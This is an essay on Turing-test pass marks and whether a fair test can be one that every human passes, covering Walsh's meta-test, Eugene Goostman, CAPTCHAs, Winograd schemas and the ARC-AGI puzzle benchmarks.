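Walsh (2017) made a similar proposal in *The Meta-Turing Test*. He objected that chatbots such as Eugene Goostman succeed by dodging questions, so he suggested that every participant both judge and be judged. In the one-to-one form, a group of people and machines talk in pairs, and after each conversation both partners decide whether the other is human.

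A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it reliably spots the machines that people spot. It doesn't have to spot machines that fool people. If it did, entering a better program into the contest could make another program fail that would otherwise have passed.

The two halves guard against different tricks. A program that only dodges questions learns nothing about its partners, so it can't judge them. A program that only judges could put the same stock quiz to everyone, but people would notice that their partner was reading out a quiz. Earlier proposals used only one half, such as Stuart Watt's "inverted" test of 1996, in which the machine only had to judge.

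Walsh also suggested pass marks. In the one-to-one form, no human judge should identify the machine. He thought this might be too strict because people make mistakes too (they had scored 92% on a set of common-sense language questions), so he offered a relaxed mark of 90%. But the relevant figure for people is how often judges recognise them as human, which was 66% to 73% in the three two-party tests. People as a group would therefore fail the first half of Walsh's test even at the relaxed mark.

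People would probably fail the second half of Walsh's test too. In his version with two witnesses, a judge meets the relaxed mark by picking out the human 90% of the time when the other witness is a machine that people can recognise. People managed 77% against ELIZA, whereas the best AI judges in Hager and colleagues' benchmark always identified it correctly. Walsh made the play symmetrical, but only machines receive a result. His suggestion that the participants should be college-educated adults, or machines imitating them, would raise the standard further and exclude most people.

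*The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) describes a working game with some of the same features. Two people and one chatbot share a single chat, and each person tries to pick out the other. Each person is therefore both judge and witness, while the chatbot only has to pass as human.

### Four pass marks applied to the same results

Researchers have used four main rules for deciding when a machine has passed. Some of the best-known disagreements about language models arise because people apply different rules to undisputed results.

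Under one rule, a machine passes if interrogators fail to identify it in at least 30% of games. Warwick and Shah defend this rule because it comes from the only passage where Turing attached numbers to his game, although he was making a forecast there.

**50% of verdicts.** Jones and Bergen use this mark because it is what a machine scores if interrogators do no better than chance.

**The human witnesses' own score.** The machine passes if interrogators judge it to be human at least as often as they judge real people to be human.

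**The man–woman game.** On Jack Copeland's reading of Turing, a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify a man posing as a woman. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) adopts this reading and reports the New Zealand experiment. Interrogators there identified the man in 43% of games, so a machine has to avoid identification in at least 57% of its games.

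| Witness | Score | 30% | 50% | Human witnesses' score | Man–woman game (57%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% | Pass | Pass | Pass (27%) | Pass |
| LLaMa with persona prompt | 56% | Pass | Pass | Pass (44%) | Just short |
| GPT-4.5 without persona prompt | 36% | Pass | Fail | Fail (64%) | Fail |
| ELIZA | 23% | Fail | Fail | Fail (77%) | Fail |
| GPT-4-Turbo, New Zealand | 3% | Fail | Fail | Fail (97%) | Fail |
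| GPT-4, two-party test | 54% | Pass | Pass | Fail (67%) | Doesn't apply |
| People facing GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 27% | Fail | Fail | Doesn't apply | Fail |

The table uses the raw percentages and ignores the margins of error. Every row except GPT-4's gives a three-party result. The people in the last row fail every pass mark that can be applied to them, including the lowest.

The 30% mark is too lenient. GPT-4.5 passes it without its persona prompt, although interrogators picked the real person nearly twice as often. In a three-party test, requiring a machine to score 50% is the same as requiring it to match the human witnesses' score, because the two scores add up to 100%. The two rules differ in a two-party test, where the 50% mark has no clear meaning. GPT-4 scored 54%, but interrogators judged people to be human significantly more often, so they were not guessing. At those rates,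 an interrogator would be right about 56% of the time with an even mix of people and machines. If interrogators were so suspicious that they accepted only 40% of real people, a machine that imitated people perfectly would also score 40%, and both would fail.

Matching the human score is therefore the better rule for a two-party test, and people as a group pass it by definition. Its weakness is that the pass mark depends on the human witnesses. An organiser who recruits bored volunteers and tells them not to give their names lowers the mark, so a machine could pass without having improved.

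The man–woman game gives a pass mark that doesn't depend on how often people are judged to be human, but its exact value is unknown. If Adam and colleagues' 58% detection rate replaced the 43% from New Zealand, a machine would need to win only 42% of its games, and LLaMa would pass comfortably. Since their own interrogators did no better than chance in the man–woman game, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that later experimenters could skip it and use 50% as the pass mark. That is sensible, and it would make Copeland's rule nearly the same as Jones and Bergen's.

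GPT-4-Turbo's 3% can't be attributed to the stricter method alone. The New Zealand experiment used an older model than Jones and Bergen's three-party test, and its prompt told the model to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that later succeeded. Its games also had no time limit, but their length did not predict whether the interrogator was right.

### The machine that stays silent

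A pass mark also needs a rule for interrogators who can't decide. At the 2014 event, Warwick and Shah counted a verdict of "unsure" about a machine as a wrong identification, which gave the machine a point. Goostman scored 10 of 30 conversations (33%), a figure also given in Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges*. If two of those ten verdicts had been "unsure" and had not counted for the machine, the score would have been 27%, below the pass mark. Warwick and Shah describe one of the ten conversations twice, and the judge decided that Goostman was human in one account but was unsure in the other. They also calculate that Goostman's score rises to 45% if judges must recognise the person as well as the machine, which would count some of the confederate effect in the machine's favour.

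Under their rule, a machine can score a point by staying silent, because the judge has only its writing to go on. During the 2014 tests, a program called Cleverbot broke down and sent nothing. The judge tried "good day", then "silence is golden", then "shhh", and after five minutes marked the witness as unsure, which scored a point for Cleverbot. Warwick told Live Science that this happened every time a program fell silent, and that by this measure even a rock could pass.

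The judges knew that one witness in each pair was a person, so a judge who was sure the talkative witness was human could have inferred that the silent one was the machine. Warwick and Shah found that judges instead assessed the silent conversation on its own. Making judges choose which of the two witnesses is human mostly removes this problem, because a silent machine then wins only if the person seems less human than it does.

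Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, had made the same point as a joke in 1974. After psychiatrists failed to tell transcripts of PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient, from those of real patients, Weizenbaum announced a program that imitated an autistic child by never responding. He noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached. Shieber retells this to show that a program can always do well if its designers choose a character from whom judges expect little.

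Undecided verdicts can affect serious results too. In the Finnish test, three of the 36 judges were too unsure to be counted either way. The model's score is 44% if those three count against it, 48% if the researchers leave them out and 53% if they count in its favour. Whether the score is above 50% therefore depends on how undecided verdicts are counted, which most experimenters never mention.

Scoring "unsure" as a fail would prevent a silent machine from passing, but it would also fail a person at the keyboard who could not answer. Their transcripts would be identical, so no interrogator or pass mark could distinguish them.

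## Defining a test that all humans pass

A person who can't answer at the keyboard may still be able to think, so some people conclude that the test is at fault and that a fair test is one that every human passes. Writing the rules for such a test is hard, and the rules also make it easier for machines to pass.

### The fairness argument

The argument is that people are intelligent, so if some people fail a test, failing it doesn't show a lack of intelligence. A fair examiner should therefore test a machine only on what every person can do.

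The first step rests more on custom than on evidence. People adopt what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", without requiring anyone to pass a test. Under the fairness argument, machines receive some of the same courtesy.

The middle step is right if "show" means "prove", but failure can still be strong evidence that a candidate is not intelligent. If 95% of intelligent candidates pass a test and no unintelligent candidate does, failing lowers a candidate's chance of being intelligent from 50% to about 5%. This assumes that intelligent machines fail as rarely as people do, and a machine that thinks in an unfamiliar way might fail far more often.

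Turing raised this worry himself. He had done so by February 1947, when, according to KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he argued in a lecture that "fair play must be given to the machine" because people make mistakes too. In 1950 he conceded that the odds in his game might be "weighted too heavily against the machine", since a man would do badly at passing for a machine. He called the objection a very strong one, but answered that if a machine nevertheless plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

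This answer treats passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, so nothing unintelligent passes, but something intelligent may fail. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) compares the test to speaking English. Anyone who speaks English has the human faculty of language, but so does a person who speaks only Japanese. The last step of the fairness argument therefore doesn't follow from the others. An examiner can keep a hard test that many thinkers will fail and draw no conclusion from their failure.

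Turing's answer is enough for anyone who wants to know what a pass shows, but it doesn't help people who argue that machines aren't intelligent because they fail. Those people need a test with few false negatives (intelligent candidates who fail). The obvious way to estimate how many there are is to test humans, since they are the only candidates whose intelligence is not in dispute.

Kabbach also discusses a complaint by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who argued in 1995 that the Turing test can't be a test of humanity. The interrogator has to call one of the two players a machine, so if both were people, half of them would fail. Kabbach replies that interrogators judge whether a witness seems normal to them, not whether it is human, and that averaging many verdicts smooths out their individual ideas of what is normal. This explains why people fail, but a person whom most interrogators find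 odd would still fail on average. Hayes and Ford's complaint is another reason a test that everyone can pass has to be a two-party test.

### A dispute over harder tasks

In 2013 members of an online forum argued about how much an interrogator may fairly ask of a witness. The discussion began with the worry that a program built to pass the Turing test might be good at nothing else. One side therefore wanted tasks that the designers hadn't prepared for, such as installing voice software, making a video on a given theme or placing a bet with real money.

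A sceptic asked how a mute person, picked at random from the street, would manage with the voice software. Another participant admitted that they might not be able to make the video either, and saw no reason to hold computers to a higher standard than people. This participant also predicted that interrogators would keep changing the tasks, asking for music once machines could chat and for calculus once machines could compose. Machines have since learned to do all three. The participant called this changing of tasks a "Turing Test of the gaps", after the "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science hasn't yet explained.

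A defender of harder tasks replied that no single task is compulsory, so if the witness has no ear for music, the interrogator moves on to something else. Turing's sample witness, asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, declines because he "never could write poetry", and the questions continue. On this view a machine fails only if it shows a pattern of inability that no person would have. A blind man couldn't make the video, but he would be convincingly blind in the rest of the conversation and could do something comparable with sound or touch.

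The sceptics doubted that anyone could recognise such a pattern. A machine can also say that it has no ear for music. One participant, who had no ear for music and couldn't make videos, paint or write poems, pointed out that an interrogator who took such people for machines would often be wrong. The defender answered that a competent interrogator would include tasks that need no creativity.

The defender's idea is sound in principle, because an ideal interrogator would do this, comparing how often people and machines would produce a given set of answers. In practice, interrogators don't know what patterns people show and have to rely on their own experience, which may be narrow. In Kabbach's example, a user of a software engineers' forum proposed the question "That September 11th thing was amazing, wasn't it?" because a person would get the reference. Another user objected that this was unfair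 to the machines, guessing that 70% of the world's population would not get it.

Taken literally, the defender's rule also requires the interrogator to accept anything that some person might produce, including silence. The person who started the discussion later settled for requiring only that a machine not be extremely stupid at anything in which people have minimal competence. This requirement does not specify which things people are minimally competent at.

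### Who counts as "all humans"

A specification needs a population and a standard for passing. The standard might be that every person in the population passes with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.01. A 99% average pass rate would not be enough, because it could mean either that everyone fails one time in a hundred or that one person in a hundred fails every time, which would be unfair to that person.

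Choosing the population is harder. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about whether a computer will pass by 2029. The rules define a human as a biological person whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines or genetic engineering. This definition includes newborn babies and people in a coma, who would fail any test that requires a reply. The bet avoids this problem because a committee picks the three people who compete with the computer.

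An organiser who wants to include nearly everyone has to adjust the test for people it would otherwise exclude, and each adjustment has a drawback.

| Group | Obstacle | Possible adjustment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who can't read or type | They can't take in the questions or send answers | A helper reads aloud and types | The helper's wording affects the verdict |
| Young children | They know little and tire quickly | Short sessions with simple questions | A machine also needs to know less |
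| People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke | They struggle to find or understand words, though they may reason well | Yes-or-no questions, or pictures to point at | Guessing gets half the yes-or-no answers right |
| Speakers of other languages | They share no language with the interrogator | Interrogators for every language | Each language needs its own experiment |

Ignoring the language barrier would make the test meaningless. Kabbach imagines interrogators who know no English questioning people and machines that write only in English. The interrogators could only guess, so any machine would do as well as the people. Middlesex University's *Improvements to the Turing Test* makes the same point about witnesses who type in Chinese, and notes that an organiser could pick three-year-olds as judges. A very gullible judge would pass every human and every machine. A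 specification therefore also needs a check that judges can recognise a weak machine, such as ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's test.

The organiser could instead limit "all humans" to adults who can chat in the interrogator's language. This is reasonable if the organiser sets the limit before the test, because excluding people for failing would make any test universal. The limit also weakens the fairness argument, because the people it excludes can also think.

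Coaching could raise the human pass rate too. Warwick and Shah, whom Kabbach quotes, advise human witnesses not to reveal how much they know, since the judge may decide they are "too clever to be human". Kabbach objects that witnesses then behave as they think judges expect instead of normally. If everyone passed after coaching, the test would partly measure how well people follow advice about judges' prejudices.

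### How many people to test

No experiment can test everyone, so a claim that all humans pass rests on a sample. If a fraction p of the population would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen people all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes and no failures, which is about 3/n. If 300 people in a row pass, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people, so tens of millions could still fail. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 passes with no failures, and one failure among 3,000 people would raise it to about 0.16%.

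The calculation also assumes a random sample. Kabbach warns that experimental psychology draws its participants mostly from Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies, so a test that they all pass may suit only people like them. Turing similarly compared generalising from a few examples to the way most English children decide that "everybody speaks English".

Testing 300 people in one conversation each can show only that the average failure rate is low. Checking that one particular person passes at least 99% of the time takes about 300 conversations without a wrong verdict. Doing this for each of 300 people would take 90,000 conversations, or 7,500 hours at five minutes each.

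Present tests fall far below this standard, since judges in the large two-party experiments recognised only 66% to 73% of real people. One remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges. If each judge independently recognises a person 70% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right 92% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. But a majority vote lowers the chance of passing for anyone whom most judges misread. A person whom each judge recognises 40% of the time passes 25% of the time with 11 judges and 15% of the time with 25. None of Warwick's six interrogators in 2012 judged him to be human, so he may have been such a person that day.

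### A menu of tasks

Under the proposal that no single task should be compulsory, people could choose a task from a menu. Suppose the menu has eight tasks, 60% of people can do each one, and the ability to do one is independent of the ability to do the others. Each task alone would exclude 40% of people, but only 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, would be unable to do any of them.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the abilities are independent, and they won't be if all eight tasks require the witness to read the instructions. Suppose 5% of people can't do any of the tasks, and about 63% of the rest can do any given one. The pass rate for each task is still 60%, but at least 5% of people now fail all eight, about 77 times as many as before. To find these people, an organiser has to give all eight tasks to the same individuals. Adding a ninth task helps only if some of the people who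 failed the other eight can do it.

A menu also helps the machine. Suppose a machine succeeds at each of the same eight tasks 20% of the time, again independently. The following figures show how often people and the machine would pass, depending on how many successes the organiser required.

| Successes required out of eight | People who pass | Chance that the machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 83% |
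| Two | 99.1% | 50% |
| Three | 95.0% | 20% |
| Four | 82.6% | 6% |

If the test requires only one success, nearly everyone passes, but so does the machine five times out of six. Requiring three successes distinguishes people from the machine much better, but one person in twenty then fails. Adding tasks would improve this trade-off if the abilities stayed independent, but it would not help people who can't do any of the tasks.

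### The easiest person to imitate

The cost of universality doesn't depend on any particular set of tasks. Suppose the interrogator questions every witness in the same way and accepts a fixed set A of transcripts as human. Let P_h(A) be the probability that a person h produces an accepted transcript, and Q(A) the probability that the machine does. These two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance TV(Q, P_h), so for every person h,

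Q(A) ≥ P_h(A) − TV(Q, P_h).

If the test is universal, P_h(A) is at least 1 − ε whoever h is, and therefore

Q(A) ≥ 1 − ε − TV(Q, P_h).

This holds for every person in the population, including the one the machine resembles most. If every person passes at least 99% of the time, and the machine's behaviour is within 0.2 of just one person's, the machine passes at least 79% of the time, even if it resembles nobody else. If the population includes somebody who never replies, a machine that is switched off behaves exactly like that person and passes at least 99% of the time.

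Adding a person to the population can raise this guaranteed minimum but never lower it, because the machine gains another person to imitate. The designers can choose whom it imitates, and they will look for someone who gives short answers and whose ignorance surprises nobody. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, which described a terse 19-year-old, worked partly in this way.

The formula gives a machine's minimum pass rate. A machine can pass more often if, for example, the interrogator overlooks differences. The formula holds only if the interrogator applies one rule to all witnesses, and an organiser can change that.

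The organiser could choose whom the machine imitates. Each human witness would appear as himself or herself, and the interrogator would know roughly who to expect, such as a retired nurse from Leeds. The organiser would assign the machine one of these descriptions at random, and it would have to convince an interrogator expecting that person. The machine's minimum pass rate then depends on its average distance over all the descriptions rather than the smallest. Suppose there are ten kinds of person, and the machine's distance is 0.3 from one kind and 0.9 from each of the others. With ε at 0.01, a machine that picks its own character passes at least 69% of the time, while one assigned a character at random is guaranteed only 15%. All humans can still pass, as long as each is convincing as himself or herself.

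### Eugene Goostman

The programmers Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen developed the chatbot Eugene Goostman in St Petersburg in 2001. Its character is a Ukrainian boy of 13 from Odesa, whose father works as a gynaecologist and who keeps a guinea pig. Veselov explained that a boy of this age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". The character's age excuses gaps in his knowledge, and his grammatical mistakes are excused because English is a foreign language for him.

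The character helped Goostman finish second in the Loebner Prize contests of 2005 and 2008. It convinced 29% of the judges at Bletchley Park in 2012 and 33% two years later, which the organisers announced as a pass.

If every human must pass the test, it is hard to exclude a chatbot that poses as a 13-year-old from Odesa. Real children of that age there can think, and many of them write poor English. A judge who wants to pass all of them has to forgive bad grammar, ignorance of British life and sudden changes of subject.

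But Goostman didn't imitate such a boy well. In a conversation that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in June 2014, it could not say whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, and gave nearly the same answer, with the same smiley, about an ant. A real boy with weak English would know that a camel has four legs, and if he didn't understand the question, he probably wouldn't repeat the joke about a different animal. Aaronson's questions, which a small child could answer, exposed what the defender of harder tasks had required, a pattern of inability that no person would show.

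So the formula explains only part of Goostman's success. The distance between its transcripts and a real boy's was probably large under good questioning. It passed because judges had only five minutes, were talking to a person at the same time, and made more allowances for the boy than a real one would have needed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that the constant changes of subject become obvious once a judge understands how such a program works. According to *How hard should the Turing test be* (2014), Kurzweil didn't accept that the result won his bet, and he expected a long period of dubious claims.

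A sensible test of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that poses as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, would compare it with real 13-year-olds who write English as a second language. Goostman would then gain no advantage from judges' allowances for age and limited English, because the children would receive them too. A current language model playing the same boy would be harder to tell apart from them, since it can make believable mistakes and stay in character under questioning.

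### Scoring the machine against mistakes about people

Some protocols compare the machine with people who also sometimes fail, instead of requiring every human to pass. Imagining a person in the machine's place is one way to check whether such a rule is fair.

Under the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text for two hours apiece. The computer must persuade at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. If each judge recognised a real person two times in three, a person in the computer's place would persuade enough judges only 74% of the time. The ranking condition is stricter. If four people took part and no two had the same median rank, only the top two would meet it, so about half of all people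 would fail.

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022), a question on a forecasting site, uses a more lenient rule, under which at least half of the judges must rate the machine more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses, or one witness out of five. If six people took part and the judges agreed on who seemed least human, that person would fail and the other five would pass. If the judges disagreed, probably everyone would pass. To compensate, the question requires at least two hours of conversation. It also requires all the judges and human witnesses to be experts on the failings of current AI, so the witnesses are a small group of specialists rather than a sample of humanity.

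*Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a protocol that directly measures how often judges mistake people for AI. Judges read written answers from panels of four. Some panels contain three people and one AI system, and control panels contain four people. There is at least one control panel for every two panels with an AI system, and the judges know only that a panel may contain from zero to four AI systems. The control panels measure how often judges flag someone as AI when no AI is present.

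A panel gives four answers to each of 10 to 15 open questions on subjects such as ethics, practical knowledge and self-reflection. An AI system from another developer evens out the formatting and style, and all four answers appear at once after a fixed interval, which hides reply times. At least 30 judges without special knowledge of AI rank the answers by quality and name any that they think came from AI. The machine passes if judges don't flag it significantly more often than they flag people in the control panels.

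This removes much of the unfairness for people as a group, since the machine only has to do as well as they do. It also allows for judges who often mistake people for AI. The post includes a check for whether judges flag the best writers as AI, which would detect mistakes like the one judges made about Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert.

A small experiment favours the machine, because the machine passes whenever the results fail to establish a difference between it and people. Suppose 30 judges read two panels with a machine and one control panel, giving 60 verdicts on the machine and 120 on people. If they flag the people 30% of the time, they could flag the machine in 25 of its 60 verdicts (42%) without the difference being statistically significant. The 120 verdicts also concern only four people. If every judge flagged the same person and one judge in ten flagged each of the others,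 the average would be 32.5%, which would be a poor estimate of how often judges flag people in general.

The organisers could correct this by passing the machine only if the results show that judges flag it at most, say, five percentage points more often than they flag people. If judges flag both about 30% of the time, the test needs roughly 1,000 verdicts on the machine and 1,000 on people to have an 80% chance of showing this.

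The protocol is also less adversarial than the post's title suggests. The post quotes a definition in which the judges ask difficult questions to unmask the machine, but its own judges ask nothing. A few people write the questions in advance, so nobody can follow up on a suspicious answer, as Aaronson did to catch Goostman. Rewriting every answer in a similar style protects poor spellers, but it also removes evidence and may make people's answers look more like a machine's.

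Most people wouldn't manage to take part in the test. It allows 15 minutes for a short answer and 45 for a long one, so a full set of questions takes two and a half to eleven hours of writing. Young children, most people with aphasia, and people who can't read or type couldn't take it at all.

LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against work that a language model wrote or substantially helped to write. A reader can't tell how strong this evidence is without knowing how often the filter rejects posts that people wrote unaided. Control panels are meant to measure that kind of error rate for human judges.

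Even with a control panel, an unusual person whom judges nearly always flag still fails. In this protocol, that failure also raises the average rate at which judges flag people, which makes it easier for the machine to pass.

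## Tests built to be easy for people

If judges decide who passes, someone whom most judges find odd will fail. A test can avoid this by replacing the judges with tasks that have right answers and that nearly everyone can do but no machine can. The most familiar example is the CAPTCHA, the distorted word or grid of photographs that a website shows before letting a visitor open an account.

### CAPTCHAs

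In 2003 the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart") as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass and current computer programs can't. The interrogator is therefore a computer. The classic version picks some random letters, bends and blots them, and compares what the visitor types with the original letters. Designers can publish the whole program, because knowing how it draws the pictures doesn't help anyone read them.

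Von Ahn and colleagues also defined "most humans" precisely. They called a test (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β. A test that every human passes would need α = 1 and a β close to 1. They did not set either number and said that only experiments could establish them. They also noted that colour-blind people might fail a test that depends on telling colours apart.

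People have done poorly on CAPTCHAs in experiments. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) found that people read distorted text correctly in only 50% to 84% of cases, depending on the type, and took 9 to 15 seconds. Bots (automated programs) solved CAPTCHAs of various kinds 85% to 100% of the time, mostly above 96%, and were nearly always faster. The difference in speed was smallest on Google's image challenge, reCAPTCHA, in which the user clicks on the squares that contain, say, a bus. People took 18 seconds and bots took 17.5.

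The 50% to 84% range probably understates people's accuracy, because the researchers estimated it from how often people's answers agreed and counted a wrong capital letter as an error. An earlier study found that people read eBay's distorted text with 93% accuracy, but most of the bots scored higher than that.

Websites let visitors try again, which helps both people and bots. Within three tries, someone who reads 70% of the pictures correctly gets through 97% of the time, and a bot that reads 20% gets through 49% of the time. A spammer can run that bot thousands of times a day. The *captcha notes* from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, cite research from about 2015 in which ordinary character-recognition software could already break about 20% of traditional CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA therefore stops working long before bots read the pictures as well as people do.

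Designers responded with photographs and then with a checkbox, which depends more on the visitor's behavior than on ability. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 people who met reCAPTCHA's second version on a real website over 13 months. They got better at the checkbox with practice, and their times varied with education, which is a problem for a test that should require only being human. The researchers concluded that website owners should stop using this version. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and two colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that an image-recognition program had solved all of its image challenges, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier attacks, and that Google's system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history.

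Some people fail CAPTCHAs however often they try. Blind people usually browse with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud and needs a text description of each picture. An image CAPTCHA can't include a useful description, because bots would read it too. Many sites also offer a recording of spoken characters, but deaf people can't use it. Helen Keller, Turing's example of someone who learned without sight or hearing, would have failed both versions. W3C's *Introduction to "Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA"* also lists people with low vision and people with dyslexia among those whom most such tests block. Traditional CAPTCHAs also require visitors to read and type English letters, which shuts out many people with no disability.

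W3C's accessibility guidelines permit a CAPTCHA if the site offers an alternative that uses a different sense. Each alternative also gives bots another test to try, and they need to pass only the easiest one. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA*, first published in 2005, was still reviewing alternatives to visual Turing tests in its 2021 edition.

### Yes-or-no questions

The Canadian researcher Chris McKinstry wanted a test that a program could not pass by dodging questions, as chatbots in the Loebner contests did. His Minimum Intelligent Signal Test allows only yes or no answers. He gathered about 80,000 items, called Mindpixels, such as "Is Earth a planet?", "Is the sun bigger than my foot?" and "Do people sometimes lie?" He wanted to find out whether a program had any intelligence at all, not how much.

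Volunteers wrote the items over the internet. An item counted only if other volunteers agreed on its answer, and the project eventually excluded volunteers who kept disagreeing with the majority. McKinstry had removed the questions and volunteers that would have lowered the human score, so people were bound to score well.

A program that guesses on 20 yes/no questions gets them all right about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. McKinstry thought that a program which kept getting 20 out of 20 on questions it had never seen should count as intelligent. People would struggle to do that, since someone who agrees with the majority on 97% of items gets a perfect score only 54% of the time. A pass mark of 18 would be fairer, because the same person would reach it 98% of the time and a guesser only about once in 5,000 attempts.

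Critics objected that a program could store the answers to 80,000 questions and then fail on a small variation, such as whether the sun is bigger than an egg yolk. The reply is that the examiner can ask such variations, because anything that knows roughly how big things are can work out the answers. Language models now routinely answer these questions, including the variations, but few people think this settles whether the models are intelligent.

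### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a subtler test in 2011. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe it as a set of twin sentences with a pronoun that seems to take common sense to interpret. Levesque named it after Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in the early 1970s. The best-known example is this one:

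- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

The examinee has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't help, because both nouns are singular and either thing could be big or small. A reader has to know that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the container, and use that to work out which one is too big or too small. Swapping one word reverses the answer, so a program with a fixed rule, such as always choosing the first noun, gets one sentence in each pair right and scores 50%.

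Writing good schemas is hard. Levesque and his collaborators warned against sentences like "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", in which a program can pick the racecar just because racecars and speed often occur together in print.

This design avoids several problems with the imitation game. The machine doesn't have to lie about what it is, and typing speed, slang and the judge's expectations don't matter. An examinee can't change the subject, as Eugene Goostman did, and anyone can mark the answers. The test still excludes people who can't read English, but examinees don't have to seem normal to a stranger.

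Adults who read English well nearly always find the answer obvious, but they scored about 92% in a 2015 study, which led Walsh to consider a pass mark of 90%.

Machines took about eight years to get there. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, when a program got 57.1% of the original 285 examples right, about 20 more than expected from guessing. One simple method from that time was to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and choose the sentence to which a language model gave the higher probability. In 2019 RoBERTa, a language model trained on a huge amount of ordinary text, reached 90.1% after further training on tens of thousands of similar pronoun problems.

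That last step is why the result disappointed people. Levesque had hoped that a program would need common sense to pass, but training on many similar problems was enough. The 2023 paper compares this to the Turing test, where programs also succeeded by exploiting weaknesses. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, wrote the paper with Kocijan and others, and its title includes the word "Defeat".

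Researchers also tried to make the test harder. One proposal was to have the examinee choose the right explanation for its answer from a list, which makes good questions even harder to write. Another was to ask for explanations in the examinee's own words, but that requires judges again. Researchers also built a much larger collection, WinoGrande, and filtered out the items that a machine could answer from word associations. People scored 94% on it, and the best machine at first scored 79%. Newer models have since closed most of that gap.

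### Grid puzzles

Winograd schemas depend on English and on knowing about things like suitcases. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles that need neither, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by making all the objects fall to the bottom. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. This takes only some basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones should not help.

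Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The best program scored 20% in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 a puzzle.

Chollet and his co-workers had by then spent three years on a successor, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). To choose its puzzles, they paid 407 members of the public to try candidates in a conference room, with $5 for each one solved. A puzzle went forward only if at least two people independently solved at least part of it within their first two attempts. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle in the finished test, and on this basis the designers call the test 100% solvable by humans.

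The typical person doesn't score 100%. People succeeded in 75% of attempts when the researchers averaged over puzzles, and in 66% when they counted every attempt at a test grid equally. Occupation, technical experience and liking for puzzles didn't clearly predict who would do well, which is some evidence that the test doesn't favour specialists, though it doesn't show that everyone can do it.

*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of similar puzzles based on analogies, shows the same gap. Of its puzzles, 96% were solved by at least two people, but the average undergraduate got 69% of answers right. Counting typing slips as errors lowers these figures to 93.5% and 58%.

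In May 2025 no AI system scored more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2. On 4 December 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run contests on his puzzles, announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private set (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, compared with the previous year's best of 24%. The designers matched the difficulty of the private and public sets for people to within about one percentage point, so Chen's system does far better than the average person tested.

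Its success also reflects a good deal of human engineering. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a freely available language model and no internet access. Several copies of the model write and test small programs to reproduce the example grids, then pass their results to another copy that checks and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to many such choices rather than any single one.

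### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets a handful of controls but no rules or stated goal, and has to find out what the game is and how to win it by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's description of the benchmark, reports that about ten members of the public tried each game for up to 30 minutes. To be kept, a game needed at least two of them to finish every level. If fewer than two did, the designers watched recordings to see where people got stuck, and revised the game. The designers also rejected any level that a program pressing buttons at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries.

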